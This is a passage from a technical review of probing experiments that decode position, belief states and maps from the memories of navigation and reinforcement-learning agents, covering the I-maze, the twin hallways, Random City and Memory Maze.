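The feed-forward column matters most for interpreting the others. Decoding position from an agent with no memory succeeds 64.3 percent of the time in the small static maze, because many single views are distinctive enough to identify the cell. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the image encoder has memorized positions in its weights. A decoder that reaches 64 percent on another agent's LSTM may therefore be using only information from the current image.

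In Random Goal 1, position-decoding accuracy is 51.1 percent for the plain LSTM and 51.8 percent for the feed-forward agent, and the two agents earn about the same reward. Having a recurrent memory did not mean that the LSTM agent used it to work out where it was.

The depth-predicting agent reaches 85.5 percent in the same maze. The extra 34 points may not come from its memory alone, because this agent also has a second LSTM, velocity and action inputs, and image features that the depth target helped to train. Better features alone would make single views easier to identify. Decoding position from this agent's image features, before they enter either LSTM, would show how much the memory adds.

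Training time also matters. When Mirowski and colleagues doubled it in Random Goal 2, the plain LSTM's accuracy rose from 33.4 to 64.1 percent (the paper's text gives 66.5) and its average score rose from 57 to 90. The depth-predicting agent's accuracy rose less, from 72.4 to 80.6 percent, so much of the plain LSTM's initial deficit came from slow learning.

### The I-maze

In these four mazes, agents whose position is easier to decode tend to earn more reward, but the I-maze is an exception. It is shaped like a capital I, with a central corridor and two arms at each end. The agent spawns in the corridor, and the goal sits in an alcove in one of the four arms, where the agent cannot see it from a distance. The goal stays in the same arm throughout an episode and moves between episodes. Opposite branches look nearly identical apart from a few visual cues.

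| Agent | Position accuracy | Score | Time to first find | Average time to later finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 42.2% | 102 | 9.3 s | 9.0 s |
| Plain LSTM | 87.8% | 203 | 15.3 s | 3.2 s |
| Stacked, depth from image features, loop closure | 68.5% | 252 | 10.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Stacked, depth from second LSTM | 62.3% | 269 | 8.8 s | 2.5 s |
| Stacked, both depth targets and loop closure | 61.0% | 251 | 9.9 s | 2.5 s |

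The stacked agents earn more reward than the plain LSTM and return to the goal faster, yet the decoder identifies their position correctly far less often. If they were unsure which end of the maze they were in, they would often set off the wrong way after a respawn, and their average return times would be longer.

Mirowski and colleagues propose that the symmetry of the maze leads to a symmetric policy, which need not be sensitive to the agent's exact position. This could work because rotating the maze by 180 degrees moves the top left arm onto the bottom right one. An agent walking up the corridor towards a goal at the top left makes the same moves as an agent walking down it towards a goal at the bottom right, since both go straight on and then turn left. To act well, the agent needs to know whether it is heading for the goal's end of the corridor and on which side the goal lies, but not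 whether that end is the top or the bottom.

The agent's internal activations fit this account. Mirowski and colleagues recorded the LSTM's cell state over many episodes and plotted it with t-SNE, which places similar activations close together on a plane. The plain LSTM's activations formed four clusters, one for each goal location. The activations of the stacked agent with 68.5 percent accuracy formed two main clusters, each combining a pair of diagonally opposite arms. This suggests that the stacked agent has two sub-policies rather than the plain LSTM's four.

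The clusters are only indirect evidence about position because they group episodes by the goal's location, not the agent's. Reducing 256 numbers to a two-dimensional plot can also hide a distinction that a decoder would detect.

The stacked agents' decoding accuracies of 61 to 68.5 percent are too high for the symmetry to be complete. If the memory held the agent's position perfectly except for which way round the maze was, the decoder would have to choose between two opposite cells. It would be right about half the time if the agent visited both equally often. The decoded layer must therefore hold some information about which end of the maze is which.

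The agent also needs this information only briefly. After a respawn, it has to use one of the sparse cues to find out which end it is facing and compare that with its memory of the goal. It can then drop the absolute direction and keep track only of whether it is facing towards the goal or away from it.

### Other reasons for the low accuracy

The decoder read only the second LSTM. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the first one supplies information about the current goal. If the first LSTM stores that the goal is at the top of the maze and the second stores that the agent is at the same end as the goal, the two together determine that the agent is at the top, but neither does alone. The plain LSTM agent has a single layer, so its decoder had access to the agent's entire memory.

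Even if both facts were in the same layer, a linear decoder could fail to recover whether the agent is at the top. The agent is at the top if the goal is at the top and the agent is at the goal's end, or if the goal is at the bottom and the agent is at the other end. No weighted sum of the two facts gets all four combinations right, but a small nonlinear decoder could.

The depth target may also have contributed. Every stacked agent in the I-maze comparison predicts depth, but opposite arms have the same shape, so predicting depth does little to train the network to preserve the cues that distinguish them. The same target could help in less symmetric mazes, where a corridor's shape gives some information about its location.

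The agents also take different routes. The plain LSTM needs 15.3 seconds to find the goal for the first time, against 8.8 for the best stacked agent, so its decoder is trained and tested on a different mix of positions. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, points out that testing a decoder on an agent's own behaviour measures both how well the memory tracks the state and how few states the agent visits. Allchin therefore reports accuracy relative to always guessing the most common state, and repeats the decoding on random behaviour. Mirowski and colleagues' table has neither correction, and with only one agent per row, it doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

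The decoder's errors would help decide between these explanations. If most of them put the agent in the exactly opposite cell, the memory holds the agent's position up to the symmetry of the maze. Errors scattered over neighbouring cells would mean the memory is simply less precise.

Whichever explanation is right, an agent can navigate well even when a decoder predicts its position poorly. The agent may not need the distinction that the decoder is meant to recover. In a setting where the correct belief is known, the networks of Lambrechts and colleagues lost information about irrelevant variables during training, which supports this reading.

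### Later work on symmetry and reward

Nobody appears to have repeated the I-maze comparison, but two studies from 2026 test parts of the explanation. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks of the same design on a branching labyrinth with six left-or-right choices before the goal. One learned by PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, and the other by DQN, which learns the value of each action and picks the best. Both solved the maze. The PPO network had similar internal activations at places that share the same best action, while the DQN network had similar activations at places that are equivalent under the maze's symmetry. A third method, which learns values but collects its data as PPO does, produced the same pattern as DQN, so the difference seems to come from what the network learns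 to output.

This supports the idea that training can merge places an agent has no need to separate. It cannot establish which kind of merging happened in the I-maze, where two situations related by the 180-degree turn have the same best action and the same value. The labyrinth networks also had no memory and saw the whole maze from above. Halvagal and colleagues note that their method would need to be extended to cover recurrent agents or agents that see only part of their environment.

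Allchin's results are a reason for caution in generalizing from the I-maze. In these experiments, an agent steers a small machine with a hidden state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and the agent is rewarded only if the machine ends in the right state. The history always determines the state, so an ideal observer would have no uncertainty. On 103 new machines in which no symbol ever merges two states, 86 agents fell short of the threshold for a decodable state. Most of them also earned little reward, and high reward without a decodable state was rare.

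Low decodability is thus more often a sign of poor learning than of an efficient memory, at least on tasks like these. More training sometimes raises decodability. On a task that requires counting modulo three, five times as much training raised reward from 51 to 95 percent of the best possible, and the decoder's advantage over always guessing the most common state grew from 2 to 34 percentage points. The same extra training changed nothing on the even-or-odd task. The stacked agents in the I-maze differ because their reward was high.

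Recent work in DeepMind Lab also shows that agents can navigate well without units tuned to single places. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) used a maze with uniform wall textures, so views gave little information about position. An LSTM agent reached the goal in 93 percent of episodes, but its units were not each tuned to a single location. A decoder might still recover position by combining the activity of many units.

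Lin and colleagues also built an agent whose memory passes visual features along fixed chains of units, and tested whether it uses its spatially tuned units. In a layer that reads from this memory, they shuffled the outgoing weights of the 32 units that carried the most information about position. The success rate fell by only 4.9 percent, but the average path to the goal grew from 1,065 to 2,794 frames. Shuffling the 32 least informative units did not worsen performance. The agent evidently relied on the informative units, although shuffling disrupted all the information they carried, not only position.

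## Two identical hallways and a symmetric room

The maze agents of Mirowski and colleagues learned largely from reward, so their memories may have merged places that require the same moves. A network that learns by predicting future observations has to separate any two places whose future views differ, even if the difference doesn't affect reward. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo and colleagues trained recurrent networks this way and decoded their memory to see whether it held both position and uncertainty about position.

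All the data came from a random policy, which chose movements without using the images or the memory. This avoids one problem with the maze results, where each agent took its own routes and some routes may have made position easier to guess. But only the prediction networks read the memory, so the experiments cannot show whether an agent would act on a stored belief.

### Three prediction objectives

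In all three methods, an encoder turns each camera image into a list of features $z_t$, which feeds a recurrent network with memory $h_t$. The methods differ in what the network must predict from $h_t$.

The simplest objective is to predict the next image. Suppose the agent is about to walk out of one of two look-alike hallways, with a red wall beyond hallway A and a blue wall beyond hallway B. The network has to output a single image, and a purple blend of the two views gives the smallest expected squared error. The shade depends on the probability of each hallway, so the best blend is redder if hallway A has a probability of 0.8 than if it has 0.5. Next-frame prediction can therefore train a memory to hold the right probabilities, although the output never shows two separate possibilities.

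Contrastive prediction replaces drawing the image with recognising it. A classifier receives the memory $h_t$ and the features $z$ of some image, and judges whether that image really came $k$ steps later or from elsewhere in the data. If half the pairs are genuine, the best possible classifier gives these odds:

$$\frac{D(h_t,z)}{1-D(h_t,z)}=\frac{p(z_{t+k}=z\mid h_t)}{p(z)}$$

$D$ is the classifier's probability that the pair is genuine, and $p(z)$ is how common such an image is overall. Suppose red walls and blue walls each fill 2 percent of all images. If an agent about to leave a hallway is equally likely to be in either one, the odds are 0.5/0.02 = 25 for red and the same for blue. If the probability of hallway A is 0.8, the odds are 40 for red and 10 for blue. The classifier's odds can therefore represent both possible views and their weights.

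A future image also depends on where the agent goes, which weakens this objective. After ten random movements, the agent may be facing the coloured wall, a side wall or the hallway it came from. Plain contrastive prediction averages over all these routes, so the future image is only a weak training signal about the present position. Predicting one step ahead avoids most of this problem, but consecutive images are so similar that the classifier can often succeed by comparing them, without the memory holding anything older.

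Action-conditional contrastive prediction adds the movements that the agent actually made. A second recurrent network starts from the memory and reads the future actions one at a time, without seeing any images:

$$c_{t,0}=h_t,\qquad c_{t,k}=w(c_{t,k-1},\,a_{t+k-1})$$

The classifier then compares $c_{t,k}$ with the candidate image. Since the route is known, most of the remaining uncertainty about the future view comes from uncertainty about where the agent was at step $t$. The second network can get information about that place only from $h_t$. Guo and colleagues found that, in visually complex environments, contrastive prediction produced accurate beliefs only when it covered several steps and was conditioned on the future actions.

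Researchers still use the method. *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation* (2020) added it to the training of agents that navigate to given coordinates, and *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) uses a version of it to train a model that predicts the consequences of actions.

### A gridworld with a small window

In the first experiment, the agent moves through a gridworld and sees only a 5 by 5 window of cells. The decoder outputs a probability for each pose (position and heading).

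In Guo and colleagues' example, the decoded belief starts out wide and shrinks even before the agent sees a wall, because the agent's moves exclude some poses. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of 15 cells and can see two cells in each direction. If it sees no wall, it must be in cells 3 to 13. If it then moves three cells to the right and still sees no wall, it must be in cells 6 to 13. The move reduces the candidates from eleven to eight, although every observation was the same empty floor.

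At step 32 a wall comes into view, and the decoded belief narrows to three neighbouring states. The ambiguity disappears about 20 steps later. Until then, the memory has to contain enough information about the earlier wall and the moves since for the decoder to shift the three candidates correctly.

We would expect this order of events from a Bayes filter. However, three neighbouring states form a single peak, so the example does not test whether the memory can hold separate hypotheses. It also involves ruling states out rather than weighing noisy evidence for and against them.

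As in the lamp example, a plain record of recent moves and observations could produce the same result, so a control with an untrained memory is important. Kuo and colleagues studied an agent that chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payout rates, and they could map its recurrent layer's activity closely onto the correct belief even before training.

### Two identical hallways

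Testing for separate hypotheses requires a place where the agent stays unsure between distant positions for many steps. Ordinary 3D levels rarely have such places because a single view often identifies the agent's cell, as the results for agents without memory in DeepMind Lab showed. Guo and colleagues therefore built a level with two identical hallways.

While the agent is inside a hallway, the decoder assigns probability to two positions, one in each hallway. Once the agent leaves and sees something that differs between the two exits, the decoded belief narrows to a single position. A Bayes filter would do the same if the agent started equally often in both hallways.

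The evidence for this is a set of example frames. They show that the decoded belief can have two peaks in a 3D environment, but not how often this happens, how close the two weights are to one half, or how reliably the belief settles on the correct position.

The two peaks would also appear if the memory stored nothing about which hallway the agent is in. They require only information about how far along the hallway it is, which could come from the memory or perhaps from the latest image alone. The collapse to one peak after the exit may not depend on memory either, because the view outside may be enough to identify the hallway.

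A harder test would have the agent walk out, see which hallway it was in, and walk back in. Its view would again fit both hallways, but the correct belief would now have only one peak. Unlike a decoder reading a good memory, one that read only the current image would return to an even split. Another useful variation would place a faint, unreliable cue inside one hallway, so that the correct weights move gradually away from one half.

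### The symmetric room

Guo and colleagues' symmetric room has a similar faint cue. The room measures 9 by 10 units and looks nearly the same after a 180-degree turn, so almost every pose has a counterpart on the opposite side with the same view. Faint moving lights could distinguish the two poses, but the memory does not use them consistently, and the decoded belief is wider than the evidence warrants.

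A plausible explanation is that neither training objective strongly favors storing the faint lights. The lights change few pixels, so ignoring them adds little to the error of next-frame prediction. A contrastive classifier can usually reject a false image because it shows the wrong wall or the wrong distance, and it needs the lights only when the false image comes from the twin pose.

The position decoder's losses for the three best methods range from 0.482 to 0.689. Such losses normally use natural logarithms, in which case splitting the probability evenly between two positions gives a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$. This comparison, which Guo and colleagues do not make, suggests at first sight that the worst of the three methods almost never distinguishes the twins and that the best does so only some of the time.

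But an average loss can arise in several ways. For example, each of these decoders would have a loss of about 0.48:

- one that knows the exact pose 30 percent of the time and splits evenly between the twins otherwise
- one that always gives 81 percent to one twin and 19 percent to the other, and is calibrated
- one that never confuses the twins but spreads its probability over neighbouring cells

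Telling these apart would require measuring how much probability falls near the twin pose. The published losses alone cannot show that symmetry caused the errors.

The decoder's inputs also matter. In the room, the decoder received the agent's starting pose along with the memory, but in the hallways it did not. The agent never had the starting pose.

Suppose the memory records only that the agent has walked three units forward and turned round since the episode began. The agent cannot tell which side of the room it is on, so its belief should be split between two symmetric positions. A decoder that is also given the starting pose can compute the agent's exact position, so a single sharp peak in the room would not show that the agent's memory had resolved the symmetry. In the hallways, it was right to leave out the starting pose, because it would have revealed which hallway the agent started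 in and removed the two peaks that the experiment was meant to show.

The starting pose also makes the room's losses look worse. *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues, 2020) mentions that movement in DeepMind Lab is deterministic. Someone who knew the starting pose and the full history could therefore track the agent with almost no uncertainty, even without the lights. So nearly all of the 0.482 to 0.689 is excess log loss, caused either by information missing from the memory or by an imperfect decoder. If the decoded belief is split between twins, the memory has failed both to track the agent's movement since the start and to use the lights.

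This failure differs from the one the room seems designed to reveal. Measuring the agent's own uncertainty would require removing the starting pose from the decoder's input and comparing the result with a Bayes filter that isn't given the pose either.

### Objects that teleport the agent

Guo and colleagues also asked whether the memory holds the positions of objects. In one version of the level, touching an object teleports the agent somewhere else. In this version, the decoder can recover the objects' positions and the uncertainty in those positions. The decoded probability that an object is in a given place also falls after the agent has looked there and found nothing.

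Without teleporting, the memory holds much less information about the objects, and the object decoder's loss rises from 0.086 to 0.164. This is probably because teleporting changes everything the agent sees next, so the network must encode where an object is to predict what the agent will see after a step forward. An ordinary object out of view affects predictions only if the agent later turns towards it.

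However, the two losses come from different environments. An agent that teleports sees the room from more places, and each teleport reveals that it has just touched an object. Both differences could make the objects easier to locate, whatever the training objective. Comparing each loss with the loss of a decoder that cannot access the memory would show how much of the gap comes from what the network stored.

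Teleporting is not always necessary. In their 2020 follow-up, Guo and colleagues put a single red cube at a random spot in a small room and trained a network without reward on data from a random policy. They describe no teleporting. The network predicted learned features of future observations. A second task trained those features to predict the network's memory, which encourages them to reflect what led up to an observation. The decoder could still locate the cube long after the agent had looked away. When random features replaced the learned ones, the decoder could locate the cube shortly after the agent saw it but was much worse later.

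The follow-up explains that a network that can predict seeing the cube again when the agent turns round must have kept the cube's position in memory. The original result is thus specific to the earlier objectives and level. Whether an object stays in memory depends on how much it affects the features being predicted, and teleporting is one way to increase that effect.

Even rewarding an agent for visiting objects does not guarantee that its memory contains information about them. In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) rewarded agents for visiting each object in an L-shaped room, then trained a decoder to answer questions about the objects from the agents' memory. They compared action-conditional contrastive prediction with SimCore, which learns a probability distribution over future images. *Shaping Belief States with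 Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019) introduced SimCore and also decodes maps from memory. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | No images | LSTM, reward only | Action-conditional contrastive | SimCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 29 | 31 | 32 | 60 |
| Shape of the object with a given colour | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 |
| Colour of the object with a given shape | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 |
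| Number of objects with a given colour | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 |
| Colour of an object near another | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 |

The contrastive agents explored well, and their memories held some information about the number of objects, but almost none about each object's colour or shape. Das and colleagues found the same ranking in a DeepMind Lab room. The classifier's task may again have been too easy, since the walls alone often reveal whether an image fits the agent's route. SimCore has to model the whole image, including the objects.

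These questions concern the identity of objects more than their location, so they do not contradict the teleport result. They do show that predictive training that works well for position can leave out other facts about the same room.

### Correct beliefs, graded evidence and use

Guo and colleagues did not compare the decoded belief with a correct one, vary the strength of the evidence, or use an agent that acts on the memory. Later studies have done each of these things, but none has done all three for an agent unsure of its own position.

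Lambrechts and colleagues also trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a 50-cell corridor, where each move had a 30 percent chance of going in a random direction. The agent gradually becomes unsure how far along the corridor it is, and the maze is small enough that the correct belief is easy to compute exactly at every step with Bayes' rule. Mutual information between memory and this belief rose with return, with a linear correlation of 0.55, and was at least 4.5 bits for the best policies. But the uncertainty is about distance along one corridor, and the sign at the start always shows the correct way to turn, so the task doesn't require the agent to weigh two separate places against each other.

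In the Tiger task, Kuo and colleagues give the agent evidence of varying strength. One of two doors hides a tiger, and opening it loses 100 points. The other hides a treasure worth 10. The agent can give up one point to listen for a noisy hint. If hints are right 80 percent of the time, beliefs update as in the lamp example. After two hints that agree, the belief in the treasure door is 0.94, and opening it gains 3.5 points on average. At a belief of 0.80, opening the same door would lose 12 points on average. The agent therefore needs the weights, and not just which door is likelier, to decide when to stop listening.

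In the hardest version, where the tiger can move and the hints are less reliable, only the agents whose memory learned from prediction came close to the best possible return. Their weights also transferred better when the hints' reliability rose from 70 percent in training to 80 percent. They scored about −16 on average, compared with about −26 for the reward-only agents.

The close match with the correct belief was in a narrow layer that reads from the recurrent memory. The recurrent layer itself matched poorly in both kinds of agent, because the belief was not enough to recover its activity. Guo and colleagues decoded the recurrent memory directly, so their networks may also have stored more than a belief. In most of the tasks that Kuo and colleagues checked, training the memory with reward gradients as well did not bring it closer to the correct belief, which supports Guo and colleagues'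 choice to train on prediction alone.

The clearest intervention comes from outside navigation. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the joint output of two small random machines that react to each other. They computed the exact belief about each machine's hidden state and recovered both beliefs from the network's activity with a linear decoder, which explained at least 99.2 percent of their variance. Then they replaced the part of the activity that encodes one belief with the version from a different sequence. The network's next prediction moved about 98 percent of the way to the one that fits the inserted belief. Inserting a mixture of the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. The intervention did not work for every pair of machines. The network also only predicts symbols, so the result doesn't show how an agent would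 move.

One could run the same experiment in the hallways by shifting the memory's weights from one hallway to the other just before the exit and checking which view the network predicts. With a policy attached, one could also check where the agent goes.

In *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026) gave every agent the same particle filter and varied only how a network summarised the particles for the policy. Across eight tasks, a summary that allowed the belief to be reconstructed well was not necessarily a good input for choosing actions. The simplest summary, the mean and covariance, can be nearly the same for a belief with one broad peak and a belief with two separate peaks, even when they call for different actions. Training a summary to predict a task-relevant fact often helped, but it hurt when the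 summary lost uncertainty that the agent needed to gather information.

Another response is to build several hypotheses into the memory. *Particle Filter Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ma, Karkus and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single memory of an LSTM or GRU with 30 weighted copies and tested the result on locating a robot in deliberately symmetric mazes. These networks outperformed ordinary ones with about the same number of trainable weights. However, they output a single pose computed from the weighted average of the copies, and the evaluation uses squared error, so one cannot tell from the score whether the copies represent two equally likely places.

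## Position and a top-down map decoded in a random city

Guo and colleagues showed that a decoder can recover an agent's position from a memory formed by predictive training. But a memory can encode position without encoding the surroundings. In *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019) decoded the agent's position, its heading and a top-down view of its surroundings from the same memory. The training objective with the best position decoding produced poor maps.

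The main test environment, Random City, is a flat plane with a random number of randomly coloured boxes as buildings. Every episode has a new city, so the network's weights cannot store the layout, whereas they could in the fixed mazes of Mirowski and colleagues. The network receives first-person images and the agent's actions. A scripted policy moves the agent between random places, so the routes do not depend on the memory and no reward is involved.

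### Rolling memory forward from actions

One recurrent network updates the memory $b_t$ from each new image and action. During training, a second recurrent network, SimCore, starts from a copy of that memory and receives only the agent's next actions, as in Guo and colleagues' action-conditional method.

After $k$ steps, the training objective compares SimCore's state with the image the agent saw at that moment. Because SimCore receives no images, any city-specific information in its prediction must come from $b_t$. The prediction error flows back through the simulated steps and trains the first network to store information that improves the prediction.

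The longest simulation used in training is the prediction horizon, which Gregor and colleagues call the overshoot length. They tried horizons of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12 steps. They also compared three objectives:

- The contrastive objective is the action-conditional one from the hallway experiments, where a classifier picks out the true future image.
- The deterministic objective outputs a single future image.
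- The generative objective learns a probability distribution over future images, from which one can draw different samples.

The memory was an LSTM, alone or with one of two other stores. The slot memory writes a new vector into an empty slot at every step. The Kanerva memory has a small fixed size and merges new information into what it already holds.

A small network decoded position and heading, divided into cells, and a convolutional network drew the top-down view. Neither decoder's gradients reached the memory.

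### Why predicting one step ahead stores little

In theory, a horizon of one step is enough. The probability of any sequence of future images is a product of one-step predictions:

$$p(x_{t+1},x_{t+2},\dots\mid b_t)=p(x_{t+1}\mid b_t)\;p(x_{t+2}\mid b_{t+1})\cdots$$

A network that always gave the right probabilities for the next image would therefore have to store everything that affects later images as well.

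Training a network to predict only the next view gives it a very weak signal for keeping old information. If the camera covers 60 degrees and the agent turns 10 degrees per step, five sixths of the next view is already in the current image, and the network can predict that part by shifting the image sideways. Older memory can help only with the remaining strip. Three steps ahead, half of the view is outside the current image, and from six steps on all of it is. Predicting many steps ahead therefore depends on remembering buildings that the agent saw earlier and has since turned away from.

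Powerful image models can also learn what cities look like in general without using the memory. The loss then hardly depends on $b_t$, so the memory receives almost no gradient. Gregor and colleagues had this problem with several image models before they chose a modified version of the ConvDRAW model.

Work on models of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, also supports longer prediction horizons. *Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay* reports that units tuned to particular places emerged under every form of predictive training tested, but that only recurrent networks that predicted sequences of several observations, with head direction as an input, could generate realistic trajectories without further observations. Finding place-tuned units or decoding position successfully therefore does not show that a network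 can simulate a walk through its environment.

### Good localisation, poor maps

In Random City, longer horizons improved both position and map decoding for every objective, up to a point. The contrastive objective gave the most accurate position decoding at every horizon. The generative objective gave the best maps and gained the most from a longer horizon. Adding the Kanerva memory improved its maps further.

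The mean squared error of the decoded map was about 160 with the contrastive objective at a horizon of one step, and about 117 with the generative objective, the Kanerva memory and a horizon of 12 steps. The example maps from the second configuration show more detail.

This 27 percent reduction combines the effects of changing the objective, the horizon and the memory, so we cannot tell from the two numbers how much each change contributed. The numbers are also hard to interpret without the error of a decoder that has no access to the memory. For example, if a decoder that always drew the average city had an error of 165, the contrastive memory would contain almost no information about the map.

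Gregor and colleagues suggest that the contrastive objective favours position because of the images its classifier has to distinguish from the true one. Some were taken at other moments in the same episode, and keeping accurate track of position helps to reject these. Others show different cities, which look so different that the classifier can easily reject them without a map. An agent can also track its position relative to its start by adding up its movements, without knowing anything about the buildings. The generative objective, by contrast, requires the model to account for every building in the future image, including its colour and place.

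The position result is a percentage of correct answers, so it does not show whether the memory stored weighted alternatives. In the lamp example, the count memory and the guess memory had the same accuracy. Gregor and colleagues also did not compute a correct belief, so the highest accuracy the decoder could have reached given the agent's history is unknown.

A better map did not always lead to more reward. In DeepMind Lab, adding the generative objective let agents learn from much less experience, but the prediction horizons that improved map decoding did not improve reward. Gregor and colleagues point out that these levels have permanent landmarks in the distance, so an agent can find its way without a map. Maps were also harder to decode when reward gradients helped train the memory. Those gradients may have removed map information, or they may have changed how the memory encoded it faster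 than the decoder could adapt.

### Many possible futures, one position

The last few images and the agent's action almost fully determine the next image. Several steps later, the agent may be looking at a part of the city it has never seen, so very different images are possible. Gregor and colleagues therefore describe the distribution of future images as increasingly multimodal as the prediction horizon grows. They predicted that deterministic models would gain less from a long horizon than generative ones.

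Suppose there are two building sites around a corner. One memory records that exactly one site is occupied, with both equally likely. Another memory lacks this fact and assigns each site an independent probability of one half. The average image is the same for both memories, with a half-transparent building on each site, so a deterministic model trained on squared error gains nothing from storing the fact. Storing it lowers a generative model's log loss from 2 bits to 1.

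The results fit this prediction, since map accuracy improved more with longer horizons under the generative objective than under the deterministic one. But the explanation is incomplete, because a contrastive classifier can also represent several possible views with different weights, yet the contrastive objective's maps improved little. An objective apparently needs to allow for several futures and also depend on the details of each one. The generative model's more complex image network may also have contributed.

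Uncertainty about future images is different from uncertainty about the agent's present position. If $a$ stands for the actions between now and the future image, and $S_t$ for the agent's present position, the uncertainty about that image splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{H}(x_{t+k}\mid b_t,a)=I(x_{t+k};S_t\mid b_t,a)+\mathrm{H}(x_{t+k}\mid S_t,b_t,a)$$

Telling the agent where it is would remove the first part of its uncertainty but not the second. If an agent knows its exact position but not what is around an unexplored corner, all of its uncertainty is in the second part.

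The opposite can happen when the agent is equally likely to be in either of two identical hallways and will stay inside for the next few steps. Its position belief then has two peaks, but it can predict every image with certainty, so both parts are zero. The Random City experiment did not measure the two parts separately, so the benefit of a long horizon is not evidence that the memory held several candidate positions.

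Gregor and colleagues came closest to testing uncertainty in a larger environment with randomly generated terrain. They trained a second generative model to draw top-down maps from the memory of an agent that was collecting blocks for reward. If the memory contains nothing about part of the terrain, this model's samples should differ from one another there. The decoded map did fade in places the agent had not seen for a while.

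This test concerns uncertainty about layout. The variety among the samples could come entirely from the decoder, which would produce different maps even from an empty memory because it has learned what terrain usually looks like. Showing that the uncertainty is right would require comparing the samples with the maps that remain possible given the agent's history.

### Everything stored, little decoded

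Although the slot memory kept a vector from every step, it produced much worse maps than the Kanerva memory. Gregor and colleagues suspect that the map information was there but hard to extract, which leads them to ask what should count as a belief state. Storing all past data preserves all the information a model can have, but they suggest that the aim is a more compact memory from which information is easy to retrieve.

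The slot memory could hold 1,350 vectors of 200 numbers each, but the decoder received only the LSTM's state and a few vectors retrieved from the slots. The LSTM's current state determined which vectors were retrieved, so the decoder could not search the memory for every building the agent had passed. The Kanerva memory had only 32 vectors of 512 numbers each, and the decoder read it through a fixed set of queries learned for that purpose.

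The slot memory is close to a complete record of the history. A complete record has no excess log loss, but whatever reads it, whether a decoder or the agent's own policy, must do all the inference.

Information can become inaccessible even if nothing is lost. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes a world model, a network that predicts how the world will change. Its internal dynamics are exactly reversible, so one could in principle run them backwards and recover any earlier state. Yet information can move into correlations between parts of the state, where a linear decoder can no longer read it. Just after the observed images, a decoder could read a hidden velocity equally well from the memory of this model and an LSTM-based one. The models differed only once they had to continue without new observations, so decoding immediately after an observation would have missed the advantage.

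### Walls and objects in Memory Maze

Gregor and colleagues did not release their data or code. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduces Memory Maze, an open benchmark built on the same approach. The agent must repeatedly find one of several coloured objects in a randomly generated maze, which requires remembering the objects, the walls and its own location.

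The benchmark's decoders predict the wall layout or the objects' locations relative to the agent, but not the agent's position. They receive the agent's position and heading as input, because the first-person images don't reveal the coordinate system in which the walls are marked. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the memory tracks where the agent is.

The table shows the percentage of wall cells decoded correctly and the mean squared error of the object locations, both for the second half of each trajectory, after the agent has had time to explore. The recurrent world model comes from an agent called Dreamer. During training, the model's memory carried over from one segment of experience to the next.

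| What the decoder reads | Walls, 9×9 maze | Walls, 15×15 maze | Object error, 9×9 | Object error, 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant guess) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Current image | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| Memory of the recurrent world model | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| Memory trained on the decoding task | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

The accuracy of 80.5 percent in the large maze is only 2.2 points better than a constant guess. There is no such comparison for Random City. In the small maze, the memory holds most of the layout.

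Pasukonis and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on the decoder. A linear decoder performed poorly because it could not combine the layout with the agent's pose, and accuracy improved with depth up to four layers. When applied to an untrained network, the same four-layer decoder did only marginally better than the constant guess. Even with a large decoder, then, reconstructing the walls required more than the traces that any recurrent network would contain.

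One experiment tested whether missing information limits reward by training Dreamer's memory to also predict the object locations. In the 13×13 maze, the agent's score rose from 21.4 to 37.3, compared with 55.5 for a human player. In the 9×9 maze, where the agent was already close to the maximum, the score barely changed.

The part of the memory that a decoder reads can matter as much as the decoder's size. *Facing Off World Model Backbones* (2023) ran the same test on newer sequence models, some of which carry information forward in an internal state and produce a separate output at each step. Decoding from the output of one such model, S4WM, recovered 88.4 percent of the walls in the small maze. A related model, S5WM, has a carried state small enough to decode directly, and decoding from it recovered 98.3 percent. The paper conjectures that the output mostly holds local information, while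 the carried state holds more about the maze as a whole. But S5WM also predicted distant images better than S4WM, so its memory may just have held more. In the large maze, S5WM reached only 81.8 percent.

A policy can also be sensitive to whether it reads a sequence model's output or its carried state. In *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) built an agent on a similar sequence model that outperformed the human player in Memory Maze. On tasks that demand a lot of memory, learning could break down when the policy read the output, but not when it read the carried state. Giving the policy both did not help, even though it then had all the information. Samsami and colleagues attribute this to features that keep changing while the world model trains.

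Researchers can also test memory without a decoder, by having a model replay the images it was shown. *On Memory* (2025) does this in two-room Memory Maze environments. The model first processes a trajectory, then must regenerate it from the opening images over horizons of up to 50 steps. A bad replay could come from poor image generation rather than missing memory.

### Objects out of view in recent world models

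Decoders now recover position almost perfectly from some world models. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) re-examined LeWorldModel in an environment with two rooms joined by a door. Positions decoded linearly from the model's encoding of a frame had a correlation of 0.998 with the true positions. A correlation this high leaves almost no ambiguity about position, so the test cannot show how the model would represent two candidate positions.

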